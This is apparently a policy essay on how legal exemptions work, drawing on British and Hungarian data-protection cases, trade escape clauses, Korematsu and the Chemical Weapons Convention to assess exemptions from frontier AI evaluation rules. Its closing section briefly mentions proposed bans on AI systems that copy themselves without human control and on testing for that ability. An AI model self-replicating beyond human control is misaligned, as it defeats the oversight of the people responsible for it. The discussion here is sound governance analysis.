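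They lost in the High Court in October 2019, but the case revealed how often the Home Office, the British interior ministry, was using the exemption. According to the Court of Appeal's *The Open Rights Group v SSHD* (2021), the ministry received 27,984 immigration-related requests for data in the first year. Caseworkers took 18,332 forward and used the exemption in 10,823, or 59% of those. The ministry also promised to tell people when it used the exemption, according to Open Rights Group's *"Immigration exemption" ruled unlawful under GDPR*.

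People had good reason to want access to these files, because they would struggle to correct mistakes they couldn't see. The judges noted a 2016 review of a Home Office database that banks checked in order to refuse accounts to people without the right to be in the country. The review found that when a search identified someone as disqualified, the result was wrong in 10% of cases. In one quarter of 2017, 47% of appeals against Home Office immigration decisions succeeded.

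On appeal, the exemption passed the early steps of Article 23 fairly easily. The rights it restricted were all on the permitted list, immigration control was an important public interest, and the exemption was in an act of Parliament. It failed the last step because it contained nothing specific on any of the eight matters. The government replied that officials already had to act proportionately under the GDPR and human rights law, so each decision would be lawful even if the exemption did not spell out the limits.

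The Court of Appeal rejected this in May 2021. Lord Justice Warby drew on EU rulings about the retention of phone and internet data, and held that a general requirement to be necessary and proportionate does not protect people well enough. The legislature has to consider how the particular exemption will affect people and write precise limits where they are needed. The judges therefore did not need to decide whether the exemption was necessary or proportionate.

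An AI rule that let a minister skip a model evaluation "where necessary and proportionate" would have much the same defect as the British exemption, even though it would look like a strict conditional exemption. The 90-day order in the first section is more specific because it states what the minister must prove, who must agree and when the order ends.

The court gave the government until 31 January 2022 to fix the exemption. The second version applied only if the Home Office had a policy document explaining how it would use the exemption and prevent abuse. Before the draft went to Parliament, the privacy regulator warned twice that the safeguards belonged in the law itself. The government went ahead anyway, and the same two groups sued again.

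They won in the High Court in March 2023 and in the Court of Appeal that December (*The3Million v SSHD*, 2023). Lord Justice Singh's main objection was that ministers could change the policy document at any time without going back to Parliament. The government had promised safeguards without telling Parliament what they were. Its assessment of the risks to people was in an unpublished note, so Parliament had not seen that either.

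The judges rejected some of the complaints. They thought "effective immigration control" was clear enough, and they saw no need for a fixed date on which the ministry had to review a restriction, because a person could ask for the data again and the ministry would have to make a new decision. They agreed that officials needed flexibility, but held that Parliament could write a flexible law.

*The Data Protection Act 2018 (Amendment of Schedule 2 Exemptions) Regulations 2024* introduced the third version, which put the main tests into the law.

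| | 2018 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Any organisation handling data for immigration purposes | Home Secretary's officials | Home Secretary's officials |
| Harm to immigration control | Likely prejudice | Likely prejudice | Substantial risk of prejudice |
| Case-by-case decision | Not stated | Required | Required for each right, and again on each occasion |
| Balance against harm to the person | Not stated | In the policy document | In the law, with necessity and proportionality |
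| Written reasons | Not required | Required | Required |
| Telling the person | Not required | Required, unless that would cause prejudice | Required, unless that would cause prejudice |
| Result | Unlawful (2021) | Unlawful (2023) | Regulator satisfied |

Suppose a woman asks for her immigration file, and one page gives the date of a planned visit to her home. Under the 2024 version, a caseworker has to ask whether revealing the date would create a substantial risk to immigration control, whether that risk outweighs the harm to her of not knowing, and whether withholding the date is necessary and proportionate. If all three are true, the caseworker can black out the date, but that doesn't justify withholding the rest of the file. The caseworker must write down the reasons, and must tell her about the redaction unless that would reveal the visit. If she asks again after the visit, the caseworker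 has to make a new decision.

Supporters of conditional exemptions can fairly call this a success, because nobody had to choose between immigration control and data protection. The courts found the exemption unlawful twice, and the government ended up with a much narrower text. Both the rights in the GDPR and the exemption survived. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British privacy regulator, still tells officials how to use the exemption in its current guide (ICO's *Immigration exemption*).

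But the court challenge took almost six years. Both times, the Court of Appeal suspended its ruling so that the government could rewrite the law, and the Home Office kept using the exemption in the meantime. A person can still get their file years later, though perhaps too late for their appeal. A frontier model might be obsolete before the first judgment, so court challenges this slow could deal only with flaws in the exemption itself. Each individual use of the exemption would need prior consent, as in the 90-day order.

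Both rulings were also possible because the British version of the GDPR, which the country kept after leaving the EU, then outranked the act that contained the exemption. Parliament reversed that ranking at the end of 2023. *Clear evidence of falling data protection standards in the UK*, an analysis by the law firm Bates Wells, concluded that people could no longer use the same argument against the act's other exemptions, such as those for crime and tax. It noted that someone asking about their immigration file would have stronger safeguards than a pensioner asking about their pension.

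Parliament partly reversed course in August 2025, when it added sections 183A and 183B to the *Data Protection Act 2018*. These safeguard data protection requirements against other laws that require or authorise the use of personal data. It is unclear whether they again allow challenges like the immigration case, because exemptions of this kind mostly remove duties towards the person the data is about.

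A court can strike down an exemption only if some higher law sets the standard. The EU's AI Act can set that standard for national laws that apply it. The 90-day order would be in the same statute as the evaluation rule, so its reviewer could refuse a bad order but not strike down a bad exemption. If the legislature later replaced the order with an exclusion, the reviewer could not block it.

### Hungary's emergency decree

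In May 2020, the Hungarian government issued a decree that suspended people's GDPR rights over data used to fight Covid-19. If someone asked to see or correct such data, the organisation holding it did not have to act until the state of emergency ended, when the usual deadline for an answer would start.

This case is harder than the British one because the decree looked like a proper derogation. The emergency was real, and the decree had a legitimate aim, covered one kind of data and was temporary. Article 23 doesn't require an act of parliament, so a decree could qualify.

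The first problem is the time limit. The decree would end with the emergency, but in May nobody knew when that would be, and a law passed in March had let the government extend its emergency decrees without a fixed end date. The Board's guidelines, first published that December, say that a restriction for a public health emergency fails the foreseeability test if its duration is not precisely limited. They also say that a pandemic is not enough to justify just any restriction.

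The decree was also hard to reconcile with the essence of the right. While it was in force, people could not get answers about the data it covered, even if the answers would have been harmless. The Board said in early June 2020 that suspending rights without a clear time limit would amount to a blanket suspension. The guidelines allow some delays but rule out a general suspension of all rights, which weakens any reply from the government that people would get their answers eventually.

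Even if the decree had passed that step, it would have been hard to justify as necessary. Health authorities were overworked, which was a good reason to give them more time, but the GDPR already lets an organisation take two extra months over a complex request. The government would have had to show why that was not enough and why, for example, a hospital with time to spare should not have to correct a wrong test result.

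The tests therefore identified the problem within about a month, far faster than in Britain, but they did not stop the decree. The Board has no power to strike down a national law. A national court could have refused to apply the decree, and the European Commission could have started proceedings against Hungary, but both take time. The suspended rights returned when the state of emergency ended in mid-June.

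A poorly justified derogation can end before anyone has ruled on it. The 90-day order partly addresses this by fixing the end date in advance and requiring consent at the start. An emergency exemption for AI might have to begin without consent, but it could still set a deadline for seeking approval, such as the 24 hours the AI Act allows for live facial recognition. The Hungarian decree had no such deadline.

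### What an escape should cost

Besides fairness to the people a rule protects, another argument for conditional exemptions comes from the study of trade agreements. An exemption that carries a penalty can keep parties inside a rule they would otherwise abandon. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), the political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modelled governments that sign an agreement without knowing how much pressure they will later face at home. A surge of imports, for instance, might lead a struggling industry to demand protection. An escape clause lets a government break the rule temporarily if it accepts a penalty, such as having to compensate its trading partners.

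Suppose membership of an agreement is worth 10 to a government, so it loses 10 by leaving. A shock then makes complying burdensome. The government compares what it would lose by complying, by using the escape and by leaving, and picks the option with the smallest loss.

| Price of escape | Complying costs 2 | Complying costs 7 | Complying costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No escape clause | Complies | Complies | Leaves |
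| 0 | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| 4 | Complies | Escapes | Escapes |
| 9 | Complies | Complies | Escapes |
| 12 | Complies | Complies | Leaves |

Without an escape clause, the government leaves when it faces the largest shock. If the clause is free to use, the government stays but breaks the rule at every shock, so its membership means little. At a price of 4, the government follows the rule during the small shock, pays to escape it during the others, and remains a member. A price of 12 is useless because leaving costs less.

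The table also shows a drawback of escape clauses. At a price of 4, the government uses the clause at the middle shock, when it would have complied without one. At a price of 9, it complies at the middle shock and still stays in the agreement at the largest. But drafters don't know exactly what membership is worth to each party. If it is worth only 8 to one of them, that party will leave at the largest shock when the price is 9. It is safer to set the price somewhat lower and accept more escapes.

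Conditional exemptions rarely carry a fee, but applicants must prove necessity, wait while somebody checks, and risk embarrassment if their reasons become public. These burdens are hard to set at the right level because they affect applicants differently. A large frontier developer could produce a hundred pages of justification with little effort, though a six-week delay might matter a great deal to it. The same hundred pages could keep a university laboratory from applying at all.

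The model also leaves out whether a party has a good reason to escape, which matters in safety rules. Any party willing to accept the penalty can escape. A necessity test can refuse a party that would accept any penalty, which protects the rule but puts that party back in the first row of the table, where it may leave. Arms treaties and emergency derogations provide some evidence on how often this happens. The model fits governments and voluntary schemes best, since a company can't resign from a statute, though it can lobby for repeal or keep its AI models out of a country.

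### When tests become paperwork

Critics of conditional exemptions say that officials soon learn which words will satisfy the test and write them every time. In the model's terms, the difficulty of escaping the rule would then fall towards zero.

The later history of the British exemption gives this objection some support. In the House of Lords debate on the third version (Hansard, 2024), the minister said the Home Office used the exemption "not very often", but then said it had been used in around 70% of immigration-related requests in the year to October 2023. By then, officials had been legally required for well over a year to decide case by case and record their reasons. Before that requirement, the rate was 59%. The two figures may not count requests in the same way, but there is no sign that the conditions reduced use.

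The government did not expect the third version to change much either. Its explanatory memorandum said that the new rules did not "substantively alter" the safeguards, and the minister expected no substantive changes to staff training. Baroness Hamwee, a Liberal Democrat who had opposed the exemption from the start, replied that she had thought changing the safeguards was the point. She also complained that underfunded campaign groups had to go to court repeatedly to get the law right. The reasons officials write down are not public, though the regulator can see them.

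Supporters can answer that officials can use an exemption often without misusing it, since most of a border agency's files may contain something sensitive. The minister said that in the vast majority of cases officials removed only a small amount of data and released the rest. An earlier Home Office check of 100 decisions, described in the Court of Appeal's 2021 judgment, found no blanket use of the exemption. Many of the redactions concerned a border watch list, where even confirming that a person is not listed could help someone get past the controls. A necessity test works if it leads an official to black out one line instead of withholding a file, but a count of how often officials used the exemption would not show this.

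Supporters of conditional exemptions can also argue that the tests let people see and challenge how an exemption is used. The public learned the 59% figure because the Home Office had to defend its use of the exemption in court. Since 2022, the regulator has been able to ask for the reasons in any individual case, and people who are told about a redaction can complain. If officials use stock phrases, that will be visible in the records. Lord Justice Warby's answer to vague tests was to make the law more specific, which he expected to improve decisions and make them easier to review.

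This is a good defence of keeping records, but weaker evidence that the tests change what officials do. The Home Office checked the 100 decisions itself, before the case-by-case duty became law, and the 70% figure predates the third version. Comparing what officials withheld in 2019, 2023 and 2025, using an independent sample of files, would provide much better evidence than either. The regulator has the power to examine such files.

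A rule for frontier AI would need that kind of sampling even more, because fewer people would be there to report problems. Tens of thousands of people ask the Home Office for their data every year, and each has a reason to notice a missing page. But if a developer skips an evaluation under an exemption, no member of the public has a personal file to request. Unless the law requires someone to read the developer's written reasons, they could go unread until something goes wrong.

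## The case for blanket exemptions

If nobody reads the reasons that officials write under a conditional exemption, lawmakers might do better to exempt the activity entirely. Governments defend blanket exemptions more often than anyone else, usually for their own armies and intelligence agencies. But some of the best arguments for them come from people who distrusted emergency powers, including a judge who thought his own court had just approved a grave injustice.

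### Getting the rule passed

A safety rule that threatens a government's core interests may never become law. Exempting those interests can be necessary to regulate everything else.

EU governments had a legal basis for demanding a security exclusion in the EU AI Act. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires the EU to respect each member state's essential functions, and adds that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". In *Recital 24* of the Act, the legislators cited this article as a reason for the exclusion. They also cited the operational needs of security agencies and, for military uses, their view that international law is the more suitable framework.

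France had bargained this way before. Petitjean reports in *France enters personal data retention fray* that in February 2021 France made its support for a draft law on the privacy of electronic communications conditional on exceptions for data retention. The exceptions would let governments make phone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where.

*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) reconstructs the talks on the AI Act from leaked minutes. On 18 November 2022, the French representative told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, included the exclusion in its position that day. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future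 interinstitutional negotiations* attributes this to the wishes of several member states. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria backed France at a later meeting.

Those nine countries have about 43% of the EU's population. Four or more states with over 35% of the population can block a law like this one in the Council, so the group could have stopped the Act.

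But the minutes show only what France demanded, and negotiators benefit from sounding unwilling to compromise. Governments have accepted rules that cover national security. Every EU member has joined the European Convention on Human Rights, which does not exclude national security but applies tests to it, such as the one in Article 8.

France has also managed under a conditional rule that it first resisted. In October 2020, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments could order the general retention of phone and internet records only in response to a serious threat to national security. The French government asked the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, to disregard this ruling. Ziller (2021) recounts in *The Conseil d’Etat refuses to follow the Pied Piper of Karlsruhe* that the government argued the EU judges had taken powers that Article 4(2) leaves to the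 member states.

The French judges refused to consider whether the EU court had exceeded its powers. According to the Council of State's *Connection data* (2021), a press release on the decision, they let general retention continue because the current threat justified it. But they ordered the government to reassess the threat regularly and to give an independent body a binding say over the intelligence services' use of the data. They also concluded that the EU's limits did not endanger the security that the French constitution requires. The government therefore kept a power it had called essential, without a blanket exemption.

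A commentary on about:intel accuses the judges of misreading the EU ruling so that the police and intelligence services could carry on as before. If that is right, the case shows only that a government can work under a lenient condition.

Even if a government would have rejected the rule without a blanket exemption, granting one makes sense only if the rule still covers most of the danger. It may do so if it covers the models that companies sell to the public. But if the worst risks come from models built for intelligence agencies, the legislature has given up the most important part of the rule.

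The governments' side of the bargain isn't secure either, because a future judgment could narrow the AI Act's exclusion of private contractors. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that this exclusion conflicts with the 2020 ruling, which held that national measures imposing duties on private companies stay within EU law.

### Keeping exceptions out of the law

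When a government seeks an exception within the law, it asks a court or regulator to approve its actions, and that approval can outlast the emergency. Justice Robert Jackson described this danger in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). Fred Korematsu, an American citizen, had been convicted of staying in a part of California that the army had ordered everyone of Japanese ancestry to leave. The majority upheld his conviction because it accepted the army's claim of military necessity.

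Jackson observed that a bad military order rarely outlasts the emergency, and that the next commander can revoke it. But once judges rule that the Constitution permits the order, the principle "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any official with a plausible claim of urgent need.

Justice Jackson had seen this happen within a few years. In *Hirabayashi*, the court upheld a night-time curfew on Japanese Americans, and the Chief Justice carefully limited the ruling to the curfew. Then in *Korematsu*, the majority used that ruling to justify forcing them out of their homes, and Jackson noted that the argument already extended to holding them in camps indefinitely. The court did not repudiate *Korematsu* until 2018.

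Jackson would have freed Korematsu. He thought judges should not have tried to stop the army, but he did not want them to give its orders legal approval either.

After the attacks of September 2001, Gross (2003) developed a similar worry into a general theory in *Chaos and Rules*. Most democracies write emergency exceptions into their law, assuming they can keep emergencies separate from normal life. Gross thinks this is often impossible. He cites a US Senate inquiry that found nearly 470 emergency laws still in force in 1974, after four decades of almost continuous emergency. He also considers it naive or hypocritical to insist that the ordinary rules apply unchanged in a crisis.

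His alternative leaves the rule as it is and lets officials break it at their own risk. An official who believes public safety requires an illegal act may go ahead, but must openly admit what they did. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to approve the act or hold the official to account. The official has to act without knowing what the public will decide.

A version of this problem could arise under the 90-day order in the first section. Suppose the reviewer lets a model run unevaluated to find flaws in government networks. The next applicant cites that decision to justify using an unevaluated model on power grids, and the one after that wants to use one to protect banks. Each step is small, and a reviewer who refuses must explain why the new case is different. Under an exclusion, the intelligence agency's work would produce no decisions for anyone else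 to cite, so "necessary" would keep its meaning in the rest of the law.

But a blanket exemption lacks the safeguard both writers relied on, which is public judgment. In Gross's model, the official has still broken the law and has to say so. Jackson thought the main restraint on military power was the judgment of the public and of history. A blanket exemption makes a use of AI lawful and lets everyone involved keep quiet about it, so the public may never get to judge it.

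Gross's doubt that emergencies can be separated from normal life also applies to security and civilian work. A tool that an agency builds to track terrorists can end up in ordinary policing without any court decision to mark the change.

The 90-day order could limit the effect of precedent, since each order needs new reasons for a named model. *Hirabayashi* shows that such limits can fail. Still, a limit in a statute should bind a reviewer more firmly than a court's cautious wording binds its later decisions.

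### When a bright line is cheaper

Tests also cost money every time someone applies them. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares rules, whose content lawmakers spell out before people act, with standards, whose content a judge works out afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Rules usually cost more to write because someone has to study the problem in advance, while standards usually cost more to use because people need advice about what they mean and judges have to think through each case.

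It therefore makes sense to study the question once and set a general rule if thousands of similar cases will arise, but much of that early work would be wasted if cases are rare and differ from one another.

A blanket exemption with a clear boundary works like a rule, while a necessity test works like a standard. The reviewer of a 90-day order decides before the model is used, but the work still has to be done for each case. To use invented figures, suppose a clear exclusion costs $2 million to research and draft, plus $10,000 in legal advice for each use. A necessity test costs $200,000 to draft, plus $100,000 per application for evidence, lawyers and the reviewer's time.

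| Number of cases | Total cost of the exclusion | Total cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2.05 million | $0.7 million |
| 20 | $2.2 million | $2.2 million |
| 100 | $3 million | $10.2 million |

Above 20 cases, the exclusion is cheaper to run. With 100 cases it saves $7.2 million, but it also lets through uses that a reviewer would have refused. Suppose there are five such uses, and each could cause an accident with $1 billion in damage. If each use has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident, the expected damage is $5 million, and the exclusion is still cheaper overall. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected damage is $50 million, and the test is much cheaper. The two cost the same when the chance is about 1 in 700.

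This calculation favours a blanket exemption for activities such as small university experiments, which are numerous and individually unlikely to cause a disaster. It favours a conditional exemption for security uses of frontier models, which involve few developers and larger possible losses. But nobody knows the real probabilities, and the calculation optimistically assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes.

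Bright-line rules also help people plan. The French judges issued their data retention decision on 21 April 2021. The next day, Belgium's Constitutional Court applied the same EU ruling more literally and annulled the Belgian retention law, as a commentary from the Bridge Network notes. A phone company operating in both countries could hardly have predicted these different outcomes from the EU ruling alone. An AI developer facing a necessity test in several countries would have the same trouble.

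An exclusion offers this certainty only if its boundary is clear. Anyone with the training records can count computing operations, but a national security purpose is much harder to identify. The EU court distinguishes threats to national security, which are serious and specific, from general and permanent risks to public security. Verfassungsblog points out that a developer can't apply this distinction when it puts a system on the market, because a threat may later change from one kind to the other. The AI Act's exclusion could therefore require expensive case-by-case legal arguments and still leave exempt systems without any oversight.

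Kaplow also separates when lawmakers settle a law's content from how detailed that content should be. A conditional exemption can have bright-line rules too. For example, a law could let an agency use a model for up to 30 days before evaluation if the model runs on a sealed network and an evaluator receives it on day 31. Checking those conditions would take little work, and nobody would have to weigh national security against safety.

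### Secret threats and fast-moving research

A reviewer may also be unable to judge the case. Jackson noted that no court had taken evidence on whether the army's orders were necessary. The judges had only an unsworn report from General John DeWitt, who gave the orders and had not been cross-examined. Jackson thought courts would always lack such evidence, because the army could not disclose its information without risking that the enemy would learn it. Courts would then have to take the army's word, and he did not want people to rely on a review he called "wholly delusive".

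A reviewer of AI exemptions could face the same problem if an intelligence agency claimed that a rival state was about to attack. An approval based on the agency's word alone might be worse than no review, because outsiders would assume that someone had checked the claim.

Justice Frank Murphy's dissent in the same case gives a good answer to the government's claim that there was no time to examine people individually. Murphy pointed out that British tribunals had examined about 74,000 German and Austrian nationals within six months early in the war, and had interned only 2,000. At that pace, hearings for all 112,000 people affected by the American orders would have taken about nine months. The army removed the last of them almost eleven months after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

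Murphy didn't need military secrets to make this argument. A reviewer who can't assess the threat can often judge whether a smaller departure from the rule would be enough.

The reviewer can also be a specialist body rather than an ordinary court. In France, a commission examines requests for intelligence surveillance. Its opinions were not binding in 2021. The Council of State noted that no prime minister had ever overridden the commission's advice to refuse access to connection data, but it still required the government to change the law that left those opinions non-binding.

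Some secrecy claims also turn out to be weak. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) describes a Spanish program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. The government cited national security when it refused to release the program's source code in 2018, and Spain's Supreme Court rejected that claim in 2025. Prabu and Wisniak work for ECNL, which opposed the AI Act's exclusion. Their example shows that judges can reject an implausible claim, but it took seven years and is weak evidence of how judges would handle a real military secret.

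In early August 2026, the Trump administration told leading AI companies that it would leave open-weight models out of its voluntary testing framework. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defended the decision in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026).

Oktenli's main point is that a developer controls a closed model, so testing it before release covers roughly what customers will use. But once a developer publishes a model's parameters, other people can retrain it, compress it, connect it to tools and create thousands of variants. A government test of the original could be out of date within days and give users false confidence. He prefers testing working systems, especially AI agents with access to passwords and live networks. He adds that mandatory testing would favour large companies and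 help China, while open models let independent researchers look for flaws and spare agencies from depending on one supplier.

This is one commentator's opinion, and he offers no data on how much variants differ from the original models. Variants usually inherit most of the original's abilities, so if the original can find serious software flaws, many variants probably can too. The existence of variants is a good reason to test working systems in addition to the original model, rather than in place of it.

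Oktenli also wants the government to say publicly which kinds of capability concern it, and he thinks developers should provide evaluations that others can repeat. He concludes that capability should trigger scrutiny. Applied consistently, that principle would end the exemption for the most capable open models, much as the EU's open-source exemption excludes models with systemic risk.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that giving up safety oversight can't give the United States a lasting lead over China, because AI capabilities spread too quickly. It reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Open-weight models seem an especially weak basis for a national lead, since rivals can download them.

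### How civilian rules reach exempt users

Cheverton (2025), in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, doubts that blanket exemptions can keep civilian rules away from security work, which is what governments that fight for them expect. She describes the exemptions' boundaries as porous at best, because soldiers and civilians use much the same technology. She wrote the report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, with the defence community as its audience and the AI company PrimerAI as its sponsor. She wants to protect military access to AI, so she has no obvious reason to play down the value of exemptions.

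Civilian rules most directly affect what armed forces can buy. Many military tools run on general-purpose models that companies develop for civilian customers. If a civilian rule leads a developer to restrict a model's ability to write attack code, a defence ministry that buys the standard version gets the restriction too. The ministry's own use is exempt, but it would have to pay for a separate version to avoid the restriction. Breaking up a major supplier under competition law could have a similar effect.

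Courts may also interpret civilian rules in ways that affect security agencies, for example in domestic counterterrorism or in deciding who is liable for an accident outside combat. Suppliers may pass on the cost of compliance, and a register of commercial models could help an enemy work out which model a secret system uses.

Cheverton advises the defence community to help write civilian rules instead of relying on exemptions. This weakens the claim that governments need a complete exclusion, because even a complete one would leave them constrained. Governments that understood this might accept a conditional exemption that gave them real influence over evaluations, such as the right to choose among evaluators with security clearances.

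The overlap between civilian and government AI partly helps supporters of oversight, because an agency that buys a commercial model will often get one that its developer has already evaluated for the civilian market. But this protection no longer applies when an agency commissions its own model or has the safeguards removed from a commercial one.

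## The case for rules with no exemptions

A blanket exemption lets a government claim that its project falls within an exclusion, and a conditional one lets it claim that a departure from the rule is necessary. Some people think the most important prohibitions last because nobody may make either argument. They would rule out exceptions in advance, because the pressure for one is usually greatest in an emergency, when officials are frightened and much of the evidence is secret.

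### Rights that governments may never suspend

Governments may suspend many of the rights in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Article 4(2) lists the rights they may never suspend, including life, freedom from torture and slavery, and freedom of thought and religion. Article 15(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights has a shorter list: life (except for deaths from lawful acts of war) and protection from torture, slavery and retroactive punishment. Lawyers call these rights non-derogable.

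The ban on torture comes closest to a rule with no exemptions. In 2002, the Frankfurt police arrested a man who had kidnapped an 11-year-old boy and would not say where the boy was. The deputy police chief ordered an officer to threaten the man with severe pain, and recorded the order in the file. The man gave the location, but he had already killed the boy. In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the threat was inhuman treatment and that even the aim of saving a child could not justify it. A German court had convicted both policemen but imposed only suspended fines, which the European judges thought too lenient. As in Gross's model, the deputy chief broke the rule openly and others judged him afterwards. The light sentences did not create an exception that later officers could cite.

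In *Saadi v. Italy* (2008), the same court also unanimously refused to add a proportionality test, which the British government had requested, that would weigh the risk that a deported terrorism suspect would be tortured against the danger he posed to the public. With such a test, every later deportation case could have depended on secret evidence about how dangerous the suspect was.

Other rights on these lists are less absolute. The European right to life permits force that is "absolutely necessary" to protect someone from violence, so it contains a necessity test even though no government can suspend it in peacetime. A government can also avoid the torture ban by defining torture narrowly. In August 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that physical pain counted as torture under American law only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. Under that definition,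 interrogators could do a great deal without an exception. The department withdrew the advice in 2004. The European ban is harder to avoid because it also covers inhuman and degrading treatment.

### A ban that covers future chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same idea to weapons. In Article I, as reproduced in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *CWC*, each member undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. This rules out using them even in retaliation, a right that many members of the 1925 Geneva Protocol had reserved, which reduced the protocol's ban to a promise not to use gas first. The 1997 convention allows no reservations to its articles, so a country can't opt out of a clause when it joins.

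The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. The definition covers any toxic chemical "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exemption applies only if the types and quantities also fit the permitted purpose. Lawyers call this definition the general purpose criterion. *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, quotes it.

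Because of this criterion, the ban covers chemicals that nobody had invented when diplomats wrote it. The convention also lists chemicals for inspectors to monitor, but the ban extends beyond those lists. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, that family of chemicals was not yet on the lists, but using it as a weapon was already illegal.

The same chemical can therefore be legal or illegal:

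| Chemical | Use | Position under the convention |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | Treating drinking water | Allowed |
| Chlorine | Dropping it on a town | Banned |
| Nerve agent | Testing gas masks | Allowed, within a national limit of one tonne |
| CS, a tear gas | Dispersing a riot | Allowed |
| CS | Driving soldiers out of a trench | Banned |
| Fentanyl-type drug | Pain relief in hospital | Allowed |
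| Fentanyl-type drug | Spraying it into a building to end a siege | Disputed until 2021, when members decided against it |

The treaty does have exemptions, in its definition of permitted purposes. Most cause little trouble. For example, a laboratory that tests gas masks needs only small amounts of nerve agent, so an inspector who found fifty tonnes there would know it was not all for testing masks.

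### The law enforcement clause

The permitted purposes include "law enforcement including domestic riot control". The word "including" implies that law enforcement covers more than riots, but the convention does not define what else it covers.

In October 2002, armed militants held more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs into the building before storming it, and about 130 hostages died, mostly from the effects of the drugs. Such drugs act on the central nervous system, whereas tear gas irritates the eyes and airways. If they counted as law enforcement tools under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state could legally develop them, make them in bulk and train people to spray them, which would give it most of what it needed for a weapon.

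The OPCW's scientific advisers concluded that drugs acting on the central nervous system do not meet the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of a riot control agent. They also warned that aerosols of these drugs have a very low safety margin, because an aerosol spreads unevenly and people react differently to the same dose. Australia, Switzerland and the United States proposed a decision on aerosol use, according to the Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021). On 1 December 2021 the member states declared that using these drugs as aerosols is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The vote was 85 to 10, according to the *Condition 10(C) Report*, a US government review of compliance with the convention. The same report attributes the decision partly to fears that Russia and Iran were pursuing such chemicals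 for offensive use.

Russia wanted a different procedure. Dando (2020) summarises a Russian paper that called for definitions of terms such as "law enforcement purposes" and for amendments to the convention. These changes would have answered the question more completely, but any member can block such an amendment by voting against it. After the vote, Russia's envoy complained that the decision contradicted the convention and did not name the chemicals it covered. He told the news agency TASS that about 10,000 such substances exist and that many are used in farming and medicine.

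The second complaint is weak, because the decision restricts a way of using these drugs and does not affect farming or medicine. But it covers only aerosols and expressly leaves other permitted purposes alone. France voted for the decision and encouraged further work on the subject in its *Statement by the Delegation of the French Republic to the OPCW* (2021). The decision closed one gap in a treaty that is supposed to have no gaps, and it came nineteen years after the Moscow siege.

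### Tear gas in Ukraine

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas but bans it as a "method of warfare", and governments disagree about where warfare begins. Since 1975, the United States has allowed its forces to use tear gas in war for some defensive purposes, such as rescue missions. The Senate insisted on keeping that policy when it approved the convention in 1997.

The OPCW has confirmed CS three times in samples from front-line positions in Ukraine. The OPCW (2024) found it in a grenade from a trench and in the soil beside it. The next report (OPCW, 2025) found traces of CS or related compounds in every grenade from a second site. The third case, in OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), began on 28 February 2025, when Ukrainian border guards fired at a drone approaching their dugout. It came down about 50 metres away, and they found two grenades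 with it. Two laboratories separately detected CS or its chemical traces in the grenades and in nearby soil and plants. Ukrainians had collected the samples, but the OPCW team checked how the collectors had handled them, interviewed six people and examined the metadata of photographs and videos.

Swissinfo noted that the first team had no mandate to assign blame. In November 2026, officials from 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop using riot control agents on the battlefield and asked for steps to identify those responsible. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Ukraine has counted more than 14,000 cases involving riot control agents and other toxic chemicals since 2022. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

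Russia's denial is some evidence for absolute rules. If the convention had a necessity test, Russia could have argued that tear gas was necessary to clear trenches, or more humane than shelling them. The OPCW's members would have had to debate whether that was sometimes true. *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says that using riot control agents as a method of warfare is clearly prohibited, and Russia's denial doesn't challenge that reading.

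But if Ukraine's count is even roughly right, soldiers have ignored the ban for years, and that is also a form of erosion even though the ban's meaning hasn't changed. The law enforcement clause makes the ban easier to ignore because tear gas grenades are normal police equipment. Inspectors can usually prove a breach only after someone has used them, whereas a large store of nerve agent is a violation in itself.

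### Red lines and halts for AI

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Possible red lines included giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons and releasing systems that can copy themselves without human control. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

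A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons could work without exemptions, since the forbidden act is specific and has no ordinary civilian use. A ban on self-replication is harder to write this way, because an evaluator has to let a model try to copy itself in a sealed environment to find out whether it can. A ban that covered attempts would need an exemption for testing, much like the Chemical Weapons Convention's exemption for testing gas masks.

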